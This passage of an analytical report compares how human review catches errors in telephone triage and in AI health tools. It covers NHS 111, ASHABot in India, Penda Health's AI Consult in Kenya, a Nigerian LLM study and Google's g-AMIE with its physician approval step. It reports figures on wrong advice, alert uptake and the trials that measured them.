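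Clinicians made mistakes too. They gave a same-day or less urgent outcome to 1,468 patients (1.5%) who were then admitted to hospital within 24 hours, though most left hospital within a day. The chance of this happening depended mainly on the service and the individual clinician. The odds varied 16-fold across the middle 95% of clinicians, although all of them used the same software. These figures support South East Coast's decision to include clinicians as well as handlers in its policy.

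The study left out callers whom handlers advised only to look after themselves. Sexton and colleagues cite earlier research in which 11% of such callers went to an emergency department within 48 hours. Of those who went, 88% had urgent needs and 37% were admitted to hospital. That is 110 visits and about 40 admissions per 1,000 such callers, though some of these patients will have received sound advice and then become sicker.

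*Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients* (Lewis, Simpson et al., 2025) analyzed 972,221 calls from Yorkshire and the Humber between 2014 and 2017. Handlers working alone recommended home care for children in 0.9% of calls, compared with 31% when a clinician took part, and they sent an ambulance about twice as often. Among children who went to an emergency department despite advice to stay at home, those advised by a clinician were not significantly more likely to need admission than those advised by a handler alone. This suggests that clinicians were not simply taking more risks. However, clinicians handled a selected group of calls, and the study could adjust for only some of the differences.

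The COVID-19 pandemic showed that a cautious system can still miss many seriously ill people. *Accuracy of telephone triage for predicting adverse outcomes in suspected COVID-19* covers 40,261 patients, of whom 1,200 died or needed organ support within 30 days. The service had sent an ambulance or advised urgent assessment for 890 of them (74%), and had advised the other 310 to look after themselves or seek a non-urgent assessment. Some of the 310 may have been only mildly ill when they called, but using each patient's last call before the outcome raised the share given an urgent response only to 77%.

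Sexton and colleagues advise against relying on handlers' triage alone, mainly because overtriage would create too much avoidable work for ambulances and hospitals. They consider the clinicians' second assessment essential.

### AI triage in the NHS App

England's next triage tool will use AI to question patients directly. Pulse's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool* calls it My NHS GP. According to NHS England's *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*, published in July 2026, the tool should reach more than 200,000 patients within a year and all NHS App users by April 2028. It adapts its questions to the patient's answers and can direct them to a GP, a pharmacy, an emergency department or self-care.

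The tool's first trial was at a GP practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients. The number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29%, and patients remained as satisfied as before. NHS England's announcement includes no figures on undertriage or overtriage.

The pilot included prior review, according to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits* (2026). The AI summarized the patient's problem, and a clinician reviewed the summary before the patient heard by phone or text message what to do next. NHS England says the national version will either direct patients to a service or give clinicians the information they need to set priorities. It is unclear whether a clinician will check cases in which the tool directs the patient to a service. If not, a patient whom the tool wrongly advises to stay at home might have no contact with anyone who could notice the mistake.

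Other AI triage in general practice still involves people. According to a University of Oxford study protocol, final decisions remain subject to human review, although policymakers and developers are discussing fully automated systems. In a separate Oxford trial, the AI's summary goes to the practice's clinical team, and a trained receptionist helps patients who cannot use the app.

England already has one triage service without call handlers, NHS 111 Online, in which patients answer NHS Pathways questions themselves. It has no calls to audit, but it is covered by the same incident log and clinical panel as the telephone service. NHS England's announcement of My NHS GP does not specify an audit rate, a pass mark, an escalation rule, or a process for reporting and correcting the tool's errors.

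## A chatbot for Indian health workers that passes hard questions to nurse-midwives

ASHABot is a WhatsApp chatbot for India's ASHAs. The nonprofit Khushi Baby built it with Microsoft Research, using OpenAI's LLM GPT-4. If its reference documents do not contain the answer to a question, the software always forwards the question to auxiliary nurse-midwives (ANMs), who already supervise ASHAs in the field. *ASHABot* (Ramjee, Meena and colleagues, 2024) describes the chatbot's design and its first field trial, in the Salumbar district of Rajasthan.

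ASHAs start work after three to four weeks of training, while ANMs train for 18 months. Each ANM supervises ASHAs in several villages and usually sees them once a week at a local clinic, so ASHAs often wait days for an answer or never get one. They also hold questions back because ANMs and doctors have scolded them for not knowing basic things.

### From the question to the consensus answer

Suppose an ASHA wants to know why a woman's periods have stopped after an injection of the contraceptive Antara.

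1. She types the question in Hindi or records it as a voice message. She can also tap a follow-up question that the bot has suggested. Software transcribes any recording and translates the question into English.
2. The system searches its knowledge base for relevant passages. The knowledge base began with the government's seven-part ASHA training module. By 2025 it held about 40 documents from the Indian government, UNICEF and other health bodies, according to Microsoft Research's *How ASHABot empowers rural India’s frontline health workers* (2025).
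3. GPT-4 writes an answer from those passages, and the bot sends it to the ASHA within seconds. No person checks it first.
4. If the passages contain no answer, the bot replies "I don't know" and forwards the question to the ANMs, along with any recording.
5. Once at least three ANMs have sent relevant replies, the LLM combines them into one short answer for the ASHA.
6. Doctors on the research team approve additions to the knowledge base based on the ANMs' answers, so that the bot can answer the same question itself next time.

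If the ANMs' replies are compatible, the LLM merges them. If they conflict, it counts the votes for each version and keeps the most common one. If there is a tie, or fewer than three replies are relevant, the question goes to more ANMs. In one sample case in the LLM's instructions, three ANMs say that people with HIV get a pension and one says they do not, so the answer is yes. In another, an ASHA asks how much she will earn for a sterilization case and when. Four ANMs say 600 rupees and one says 700, but they split two against two on whether the money takes one month or two. The tie blocks the whole answer, including the amount. When one version wins the vote, the ASHA is not told that anyone disagreed.

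Voting helps if ANMs are usually right and make different mistakes. If three ANMs each have an 80% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. But if all three learned the same wrong rule, the majority will be wrong. In Salumbar, the bot told one ASHA that women should take iron tablets in the morning on an empty stomach. She thought they should be taken at night after food, and her ANM agreed. Ramjee and colleagues consider the bot's answer correct. If the bot's documents had not covered iron tablets, ANMs might have voted for the wrong advice. Doctors approve what enters the knowledge base, but the paper describes no medical check on a consensus answer before the ASHA receives it.

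### What the escalation rule misses

The software behind ASHABot came from an eye hospital, where a doctor verifies every answer the bot gives to cataract patients. Ho and Jain explain in *Lessons from deploying HealthBots with experts-in-the-loop* that the patient gets each answer immediately, with a question mark beside it, and a green tick appears if the doctor confirms it. ASHABot's designers dropped this step because the nurse-midwives were too busy to check every answer.

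Under the remaining rule, ASHABot forwards a question only when its documents do not answer it, whatever the stakes. A CHW's danger signs, by contrast, require referral even if she thinks she knows what to do. ASHABot sent the ANMs a question about precautions when donating eyes, but it would answer a question about a baby with convulsions itself if the training module covered it.

The rule also does nothing about wrong answers. Before the trial, Khushi Baby's field workers reviewed the bot's responses to 374 test questions. In 75 cases the bot had said "I don't know". Of the 299 actual answers, the field workers judged 290 accurate, though 17 of those were incomplete. They judged the other nine, about 3%, inaccurate. Three of the nine errors came from discrepancies in the government-approved documents, such as inconsistent doses.

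Two doctors were stricter. One gave 63 answers an average accuracy score of 94%, and the other gave 100 answers an average of 85%. These averages are not the shares of answers rated accurate. If the doctors used a three-point scale, as the paper does for most of its ratings, the averages and their spread imply that the first doctor rated six of the 63 answers inaccurate, and the second rated five of the 100 inaccurate and another 35 only partly accurate.

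During the trial, the bot answered about 1,350 clinical questions by itself. If 3% to 10% of those answers were wrong, ASHAs received 40 to 135 wrong answers that the escalation rule didn't flag. Researchers and Khushi Baby staff monitored the conversations, but the paper gives no error rate for them.

### Twenty ASHAs and fifteen ANMs

The trial ran for 107 days between May and August 2024, with 20 ASHAs and 15 ANMs.

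| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Messages from ASHAs | 1,761 |
| Clinical questions among them | 1,612 |
| Questions the bot could not answer and passed to ANMs | 264 |
| Questions that came back with a consensus answer | 19 |

More than half of the messages (1,040) were taps on follow-up questions that the bot had suggested. One ASHA sent 555 messages and two sent none, so the totals reflect a few keen users more than a typical ASHA.

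About 93% of the questions passed to ANMs never got a consensus answer, although the trial had far more supervisors per worker than India normally plans for. The system sent the ANMs 6,915 requests, which was about four a day each and about 360 for every consensus answer. They agreed to look at 22% of them. Each question drew an average of 2.3 replies, just short of the three required. Requiring only two would have produced more answers, but there would have been no majority when the two ANMs disagreed.

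The few consensus answers took an average of 59 hours to arrive, and by then the ASHA had usually found the answer elsewhere. They came about a day sooner than the next weekly meeting, which is three and a half days away, on average, when a question comes up at a random time.

The ANMs had several reasons for not replying. They received nothing for the extra work, and some thought the questions too basic for experienced ASHAs. Others ignored questions they could not answer because they did not want a record of what they did not know. Some questions lacked essential details, such as whether a medicine dose was for a mother or a newborn, and the system gave the ANM no way to ask. One ANM skipped a question about BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine, because the software had transcribed it as "BCC", which she assumed was a vaccine she had never heard of.

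Errors like this also cause unnecessary escalations. In the earlier tests, most "I don't know" replies came from mistakes in transcription or translation. For example, the software had translated "ASHA" as "hope", the word's meaning in Hindi. A new reference answer does not help if the software transcribes or translates the question incorrectly. Ramjee and colleagues recommend letting the ASHA rephrase an unclear question before it goes to the ANMs.

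Some ANMs learned a lot from the harder questions. One consulted a hospital doctor before answering the question about eye donation. But the bot sent the same thanks for every reply, even a wrong one or "I don't know", so the ANMs, who were the supervisors, got none of the feedback that supportive supervision depends on. They wanted to know whether they had been right, and asked to see their colleagues' answers.

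The ANMs' replies can't have added much to the knowledge base, since they produced only 19 consensus answers in three and a half months. Khushi Baby had done more in advance by collecting 197 questions that ASHAs often ask, finding that the bot could not answer 76 of them, and adding documents on the missing topics.

### What ASHAs asked and what they held back

ASHAs asked the bot questions they would not put to a supervisor. One asked about vaginal discharge and itching, which she could not discuss openly with a male doctor. Another had mixed up the vaccines for two babies, aged two and a half and three and a half months, during a crowded session. The bot told her she could give the missed vaccine the following month. She was relieved, and said she would otherwise have kept going back to the children's homes to check on them.

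To encourage this openness, the researchers did not share the conversations with supervisors. The ASHA with the mixed-up vaccines might otherwise have asked nobody. But because the bot had an answer, the system gave no ANM a chance to learn of the mistake, check on the babies or help prevent a repeat. A CHW's paper form at least leaves a record her supervisor can read.

Doubts about privacy also kept some ASHAs from asking questions. One typed a question about menstruation and then deleted it because she thought the male field worker who had introduced her to the bot was writing the replies. Another did not ask about domestic violence because she feared that someone would trace the question to her and that the woman's family would be harmed. The project's staff were watching the conversations as a safety measure, so the belief that someone was monitoring the questions was partly correct,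 though Ramjee and colleagues describe it as a misconception.

ASHAs first tested the bot with questions they could already answer, and checked its replies less often as their confidence grew. They also trusted it because it sometimes replied "I don't know", which they took to mean that its other answers were accurate. The test results don't support this, since the bot also gave wrong answers. In the trial, 96% of the ASHAs' poll responses rated the bot's answers as helpful, but ASHAs who don't know the right answer can find a wrong one helpful.

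Several ASHAs said that if the bot and their ANM disagreed, they would be more inclined to believe the bot, partly because its welcome messages mentioned the state health ministry. The ASHA who asked about iron tablets followed her ANM instead. She was the only one who reported an inconsistency in the bot's answers, so the trial provides little evidence on how ASHAs would act in a real disagreement.

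The bot's answers also reached patients. Two women were afraid that Antara would make them permanently infertile. Their ASHA showed them the bot's reply, which described irregular periods as a temporary side effect, and both came for the injection the next morning. For *We Are Tired of Explaining*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 ASHAs about another chatbot, designed for practicing conversations about family planning. Two of them suggested playing its audio to reluctant relatives. Sehgal and colleagues argue that good counseling helps a woman make her own informed decision, which may be to refuse. An auditor who checked only the accuracy of ASHABot's medical facts could miss an ASHA using them to pressure someone.

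### More workers, fewer questions each

By June 2025, 869 ASHAs had joined and users had sent more than 24,000 messages, according to Microsoft Research. *Domain Partners*, from A4I, an Indian program that helps nonprofits expand such tools, describes a plan to grow from 2,800 ASHAs to 11,000 within a year. In March 2026, Ho and Jain reported that more than 11,000 ASHAs in five districts of Rajasthan and Maharashtra had used the bot, which had answered more than 50,000 questions.

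That is about five questions per ASHA, whereas those in the Salumbar trial sent an average of 88 messages each in 107 days. During the trial, a field worker regularly phoned the participants to help and encourage them. Sehgal and colleagues found that 19 of their 20 ASHAs, all from one district in southern Rajasthan, had heard of the bot, but none had used it in the past month. One blamed her workload, including digital reporting, and another could not afford the mobile data. The sample is too small to represent all 11,000 ASHAs, but their answers are consistent with the low average.

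Microsoft Research states that the nurses' combined answer reaches the ASHA "within hours", much faster than in Salumbar. Neither Microsoft Research nor Ho and Jain report how many escalated questions now get an answer. If the 50,000 questions had followed the pattern in Salumbar, the bot would have passed about 8,200 to ANMs, and about 590 of those would have received a consensus answer. A better knowledge base would reduce the number of questions passed to ANMs. For a larger share of those questions to get an answer, ANMs would need more time or a stronger reason to reply.

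### Call centers in Ethiopia and a hotline in Nigeria

In Ethiopia, human advisers came before the AI tool. Sieger (2025) reports in *AI to the rescue* that Last Mile Health and the health ministry opened ten call centers for CHWs in 2024. The advice differed from district to district, so the partners added an AI tool, HEP Assist, which gives the agents answers based on the ministry's guidelines.

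If HEP Assist has no answer, the call center agent must answer the question herself or find someone who can. She is talking to the CHW, so she can ask whether the patient is a mother or a newborn, which the ANMs in Salumbar could not do. But the call centers need enough staff to take every call, whereas ASHABot involved ANMs in only 16% of clinical questions. Once CHWs can consult HEP Assist directly, as Last Mile Health plans, they will need a rule for when to phone the call center instead.

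In a Nigerian trial, the human check comes after the advice. PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025) describes a free phone line that the health nonprofit set up with Viamo, a Canadian social enterprise. Community health extension workers, who have limited medical training, can use it to ask an LLM questions from a basic phone without an internet connection. In the trial, 100 workers in Kano and Oyo states were to use it for about 3,000 patient encounters.

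Medical experts were to read the transcripts the same day. If they found unsafe advice, one of them would phone the worker with the correct information and follow a protocol for reaching the patient. PATH's announcement does not name anyone who would answer during the call if the AI could not. But unlike ASHABot's escalation rule, the same-day review can catch a confident wrong answer. At five minutes per transcript, reading all 3,000 would take 250 hours.

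## AI that checks health workers' notes in Kenya and Nigeria

In the Nigerian hotline trial, medical experts check the AI's advice, whereas Penda Health, a social enterprise with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, uses AI to check health workers. Its software, AI Consult, reads the notes that a worker types during a consultation and warns of possible mistakes. The worker decides whether to act on the warning. The AI does some of the work of a supervisor who reads the register, but it does so while the patient is still at the clinic. The workers are clinical officers, who have far more training than CHWs. They study for three years, complete a one-year internship and then treat patients without a physician.

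### From a button to a traffic light

Penda first tried supervision by software in 2019 and 2020, when it built fixed decision trees for some common conditions into its medical record system. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year, though Penda was making other improvements at the same time. The trees did not cover most of the problems patients brought, so Penda added an LLM in February 2024. An officer who wanted advice pressed a button, chose a type of feedback and received a written answer.

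*A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that officers used the button in only 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months, although the share rose from 4% to 47% during that time. The study attributes the low use partly to overconfidence. An officer who has mistaken pneumonia for a cold sees no reason to ask for help. ASHABot has the same weakness because it can help only workers who think to ask.

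The second version, introduced in January 2025, starts by itself. Whenever the officer finishes a key part of the record, such as the clinical notes, diagnosis or medicines, the software sends everything written so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The instructions to the model summarize the relevant guidelines and give examples of problems that deserve each of three colors:

- **Green:** The model has found no concern, and a check mark appears.
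- **Yellow:** The concern is moderate. A bell appears, which the officer can open or ignore.
- **Red:** The problem could endanger the patient. The officer must acknowledge a pop-up before continuing.

A CHW who finds a danger sign must refer the child, but an officer who gets a red alert only has to acknowledge it. In an example from OpenAI, laboratory results showed anemia in a patient who was vomiting, but the diagnosis omitted it. AI Consult recommended looking for the cause and adding anemia to the treatment plan. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old with a fever and stuffy nose. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted the clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, to listen to his heart. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

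Penda first considered checking the notes when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then officers had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions raised too many red alerts about incomplete medical histories. Officers stop reading alerts that appear too often, so Penda relaxed the standard for histories but kept the red alert for missing vital signs.

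### Fewer errors in the notes

From January to April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of its officers at 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, read the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. After a month of adjustment, officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

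These are relative reductions. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. Roughly half of the treatment plans still contained an error that a physician considered clinically meaningful. Those judgments were not very reliable, since two physicians who read the same notes agreed on whether there was an error only somewhat more often than chance.

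The physicians also judged the care only from notes, and AI Consult encouraged officers to write longer ones, which can make the same care look better. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, paid for the study and took part in the analysis. When Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others had not improved. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

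Showing officers the alerts made little difference at first. Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red", in which the last check of some part of the record still found a serious problem. It could calculate this for both groups because the software also ran in the background for officers who didn't have access to the alerts. In the first weeks, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups.

Penda then sped up the software, appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to coach the others, and showed officers how their rates compared with their peers', much like the dashboard in Mali. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could be chance, and 13% afterwards. Because Penda also fixed slow and unreliable alerts in the same period, the study cannot show how much of this improvement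 came from coaching. The officers who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again toward the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had lost all interest in the tool.

Other officers seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and barely changed in the other group.

Penda's safety reports include two deaths, one in each group, that the right response to an alert might have prevented. In the group without the AI tool, a young adult died after seeing an officer about chest pain and a fast heartbeat. The software had logged red alerts that nobody could see. In the AI group, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after several red alerts to give oxygen and recheck the child's breathing. This happened early on, when the pop-ups did not always appear, and Penda could not establish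 whether the officer had seen them.

The colors gave useful but imperfect information about the quality of care. For each part of the record, Korom and colleagues compared the final color with the physicians' judgment:

| Final color | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The physicians found an error in a third of the treatment plans that had a green check mark beside them, which an officer could easily take as approval.

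### Treatment failure in the randomized trial

A separate trial tested whether the better notes led to better health. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They followed 9,691 patients who visited between April and July 2025. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failure, meaning that the patient had returned with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

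Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The two results can point in opposite directions because the groups had different mixes of clinics. Suppose there are only two clinics, and Clinic A has sicker patients:

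| Invented example | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 of 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 10 of 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 of 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 of 1,400 (1.9%) |

Patients do better with AI at each clinic, but the AI group looks worse overall because most of its patients come from Clinic A. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The real trial was similarly lopsided, since it randomized officers rather than patients. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585.

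The adjusted result deserves more weight because it largely compares officers who work in the same clinic, but it does not establish a benefit. The data are compatible with anything from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more, with a best estimate of five fewer. The estimates favored AI Consult at 14 of the 16 clinics, but the statistical model pulls the clinics' results toward one another, so the 14 estimates are not independent. NPR's report of a 23% decrease in treatment failures describes the adjusted odds and leaves out the raw figures.

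The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, a large drop to expect from a tool that had reduced treatment errors by 13%. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Hospital admissions and deaths were rarer still, with 14 in the AI group and 17 in the other. The panel attributed none of these to the tool. But the trial excluded patients who needed emergency care when they arrived, so it provides little evidence about the cases where a mistake is most dangerous.

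The family physicians who reviewed 2,000 visits preferred the AI group's records, which had about 70% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. The improvement was less clear in what officers did for particular conditions. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI group got the right decision about antibiotics, compared with 46% in the other group. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed, compared with 5.5% for officers without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the fever comparison involved only 315 patients.

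Model fees for AI Consult averaged $0.04 per patient, not counting the medical record system or the staff who coach officers to respond to alerts. At that rate, the $46 that a human supervisor's visit typically cost in the pooled trials would cover checks of 1,150 consultations. If the estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients is right, each failure avoided would cost $8 in model fees. Spending on antibiotics was also $0.15 lower per patient in the AI group, though Agweyu and colleagues had not planned that analysis in advance.

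### One thousand red alerts

The family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged the advice in each:

| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

The panel considered 91.8% of the advice safe and appropriate and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their decisions unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

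Only 82 of the alerts were not rated safe and appropriate, so at least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions concerned good advice. Officers rejected only 232 alerts entirely, so most of those decisions cannot have been outright refusals. The panel must often have objected when an officer followed part of the advice and left out the rest.

The human decision-maker whom developers often present as protection against an AI's mistakes can also block its good advice. Officers at Penda lost much of the benefit the alerts offered. People may also be poor at stopping bad advice. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 records from 2024, when officers still had to press a button to consult the tool. The reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 records, and in 67 of these (58%) the officer's final notes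 reflected some or all of the harmful advice. This looks like automation bias, the opposite of ignoring good advice. The officers' first drafts raised safety concerns in 547 records, and the tool's advice reduced the risk in only 118.

These figures are an imperfect test of whether officers prefer bad advice to good, because an officer may have agreed with a harmful recommendation before seeing it, and the advice did not always address the danger in the first draft. Follow-up found no patients harmed. Some of the tool's mistakes would be obvious to anyone in the room. In one case, it read "FGC", an officer's shorthand for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision".

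The measured rate of harmful advice also depends on who reviews it. Penda's quality team had earlier reviewed 100 randomly chosen cases and found no harmful answers among the 99 it could assess. If 7.8% of answers were harmful, as in the later review, the chance of finding none in 99 would be about 1 in 3,000. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. NHS 111's auditors try to prevent this problem with levelling sessions.

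The trial did not test whether patients would have been better off if officers had always followed the red alerts. Doing so would have meant carrying out 42 unsafe or inappropriate recommendations per 1,000 alerts. Officers may also have had good reasons that were not in the record, such as a patient who could not pay for another test. One officer in the earlier study complained that the tool flagged injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything. Njeri told NPR that the recommendations are seldom wrong but help her only about half the time. Her team may see five or six patients an hour, so they have less time to weigh advice than a reviewer with no other duties would.

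AI companies have released much better models since GPT-4o, and a newer one might give fewer unsafe recommendations and catch more of the errors that GPT-4o marked green. But officers would not necessarily follow more of its good advice. Coaching and comparison with colleagues had halved the share of visits left in red, but the trial added no incentives to heed the alerts.

### A second opinion from physicians who saw the patient

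In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied 21 community health extension workers at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Each worker examined a patient, drafted a care plan, read feedback from an LLM and could then revise the plan. A physician then examined the patient independently and provided treatment, so no patient's treatment depended on the worker's plan or the AI's advice. Afterwards, the physician rated the draft and final plans without knowing which was which.

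The study included 660 patients. The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of them and their diagnoses for 41%, and they said the feedback helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. In the 450 cases with properly blinded ratings, however, the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones. The share of plans that lacked a necessary medicine fell from 38% to 36%, but the number of tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients.

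Laboratory results were similar. The researchers offered tests for malaria, anemia and urinary tract infection to patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered them. The feedback led workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and add 27 anemia tests, only one of which was positive. Workers would have tested four of the 49 patients with anemia under their original plans and five under their revised plans. The physicians had ordered the test for only four, so their judgment was also an imperfect standard.

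The LLM made an average of 3.8 recommendations per patient. Another LLM compared the plans and judged that about 53% of the recommendations would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's, while 35% would have moved it further away. Workers followed only 37% of the recommendations that would have brought the plans closer and 34% of those that would have moved them further apart, so they could barely tell which ones the physician would have agreed with.

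Part of the problem was the information the workers recorded. When the researchers gave the LLM the physicians' observations instead, its advice about tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's. The LLM also did not reliably follow its instructions, which described high blood pressure as a low priority unless the patient had signs of a severe heart condition. A sample response for a patient with a painful leg joint still began with her blood pressure.

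These workers knew that nobody would carry out their plans, which may have made them less careful. They also saw many patients outside their usual work and said they would normally have referred 77% of them to a physician. Results might differ for the simpler cases that extension workers usually treat.

The researchers also sent the plans for 59 patients to academic physicians, who had only the written records. These cases were chosen because the first physician had seen serious problems or a large change between versions, so the error rates are not typical. The academic physicians found errors in 63% of the original plans and 48% of the revised ones, while the physicians who had examined the patients found errors in 93% and 90%. The academics may have had better judgment, since they had more training and gave more credit for treating high blood pressure. But the clinic physicians may have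 had a better idea of which treatments would work, because they had met the patients. This comparison matters for interpreting the Kenyan studies because Penda's reviewers also had only the records, so they may have overestimated both the improvement in care and the share of red alerts that officers were wrong not to follow.

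## Google's test of physician approval before AI advice reaches the patient

At Penda's clinics, the patient talked to a clinical officer and the AI only read the notes. Google has tested the reverse with g-AMIE, an experimental system that interviews the patient on its own and drafts a diagnosis and treatment plan. A physician reviews every case and must approve the draft before the patient sees any of it. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the system and a trial in which actors played the patients.

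AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) is Google's LLM-based system for medical conversations. Earlier versions told simulated patients what might be wrong with them. The guardrailed version, g-AMIE, is not allowed to, partly because diagnosing and treating individual patients are regulated activities for which a licensed professional is accountable. Google based the design on how physicians oversee nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who diagnose and treat patients but have not trained as physicians.

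### What the AI may not tell the patient

Vedadi and colleagues define individual medical advice as either a diagnosis based on the patient's own symptoms, history or test results, or a recommendation tailored to the patient, whether for a treatment, medicine, test, referral or change of habits. Telling a patient that she may have a stomach ulcer would be advice, but explaining what an ulcer is would be general information.

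In one scenario, an actor played Amy Zhang, a 47-year-old with burning stomach pain who had vomited twice in a week. Her case went through five steps:

1. g-AMIE asked about her symptoms, past illnesses, medicines, family and habits, and updated a summary after each answer.
2. Once it had a list of possible diagnoses, it asked questions to tell them apart.
3. It repeated what it had learned and asked whether anything was missing. Amy then mentioned that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, a sign of bleeding in the stomach. g-AMIE told her that a doctor would review the conversation and that she would receive instructions by email.
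4. It wrote a medical note with her account, any measurements, a ranked list of diagnoses and a plan, and drafted a message to her.
5. A physician opened the case in the "clinician cockpit", a screen that shows the transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. The physician can edit the note and the draft, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

Google enforces the ban on advice by instructing the model that talks to the patient not to give any, and by having a second component, the guardrail agent, check every reply before the patient sees it. If the guardrail agent detects advice, it rewrites the reply, up to three times. When Amy asked whether she might have cancer, g-AMIE replied that it could not discuss specific possibilities.

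To test the checker, three medical students labeled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations. All three agreed on only 80% of the turns, so the line between information and advice is unclear even to people. The checker matched the final labels 96% of the time, but those labels came from the two students who agreed most, which probably made the task easier. The conversations averaged 13 turns, so if the checker's errors were independent, it would misjudge at least one turn in about 40% of conversations, though some of those errors would be false alarms.

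Amy's case also shows that the design has no way to give urgent advice before the physician's review. The physician approved a message that recommended an urgent examination of her stomach with a camera, and added that she should go straight to a hospital if the vomiting returned. Until that message arrived, she had only been promised an email. Telling her during the chat to go to a hospital would have been a tailored recommendation, and the definition makes no exception for emergencies. Physicians who used the cockpit also noticed the problem and asked for ways to phone the patient or call an ambulance. A real service would need an escalation rule, like the CHW's danger signs, that takes effect before the review.

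### Sixty simulated patients

The trial used 60 scenarios, half of which involved conditions that physician assistants are expected to handle independently under British guidance. Actors played each scenario three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE and once with a clinician from each of two control groups. One group had 20 early-career primary care physicians, and the other had ten nurse practitioners and ten physician assistants. The clinicians worked under the same ban on advice as g-AMIE and wrote the same kind of note and draft message.

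Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases in the cockpit without knowing who had conducted each interview. Nineteen more physicians then rated the conversations, the notes and the reviewers' decisions.

| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that kept to the ban on advice | 90% | 92% | 72% |
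| Conversations that definitely contained advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Warning symptoms covered, out of ten per scenario | 64% | 52% | 40% |
| First diagnosis correct, according to an AI grader | 82% | 63% | 53% |
| Reviewer sent the message, with or without edits | 93% | 93% | 80% |
| Evaluators rated the overall result favorably | 68% | 43% | 35% |

With 60 scenarios, the difference between 90% and 92% is one conversation. Some of the lapses were harmless or even kind. g-AMIE suggested that one patient keep a more detailed log of her blood pressure. A nurse practitioner explained the term "complete mole" to a patient who had read it in her pathology report after a miscarriage and did not understand it. A physician committed a clearer breach by telling a pregnant patient with epilepsy, before the reviewer had agreed to the plan, that he or she would order blood work.

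g-AMIE's notes contained invented or misremembered details about as often as the clinicians' notes did. One left out pain in the upper right of the abdomen and then used its absence to argue against an inflamed gallbladder. The transcript beside the note lets a reviewer catch such an error, provided the reviewer reads it. All three groups also sometimes failed to recommend more urgent care when the scenario called for it, and reviewers often added it.

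### What the physicians' edits achieved

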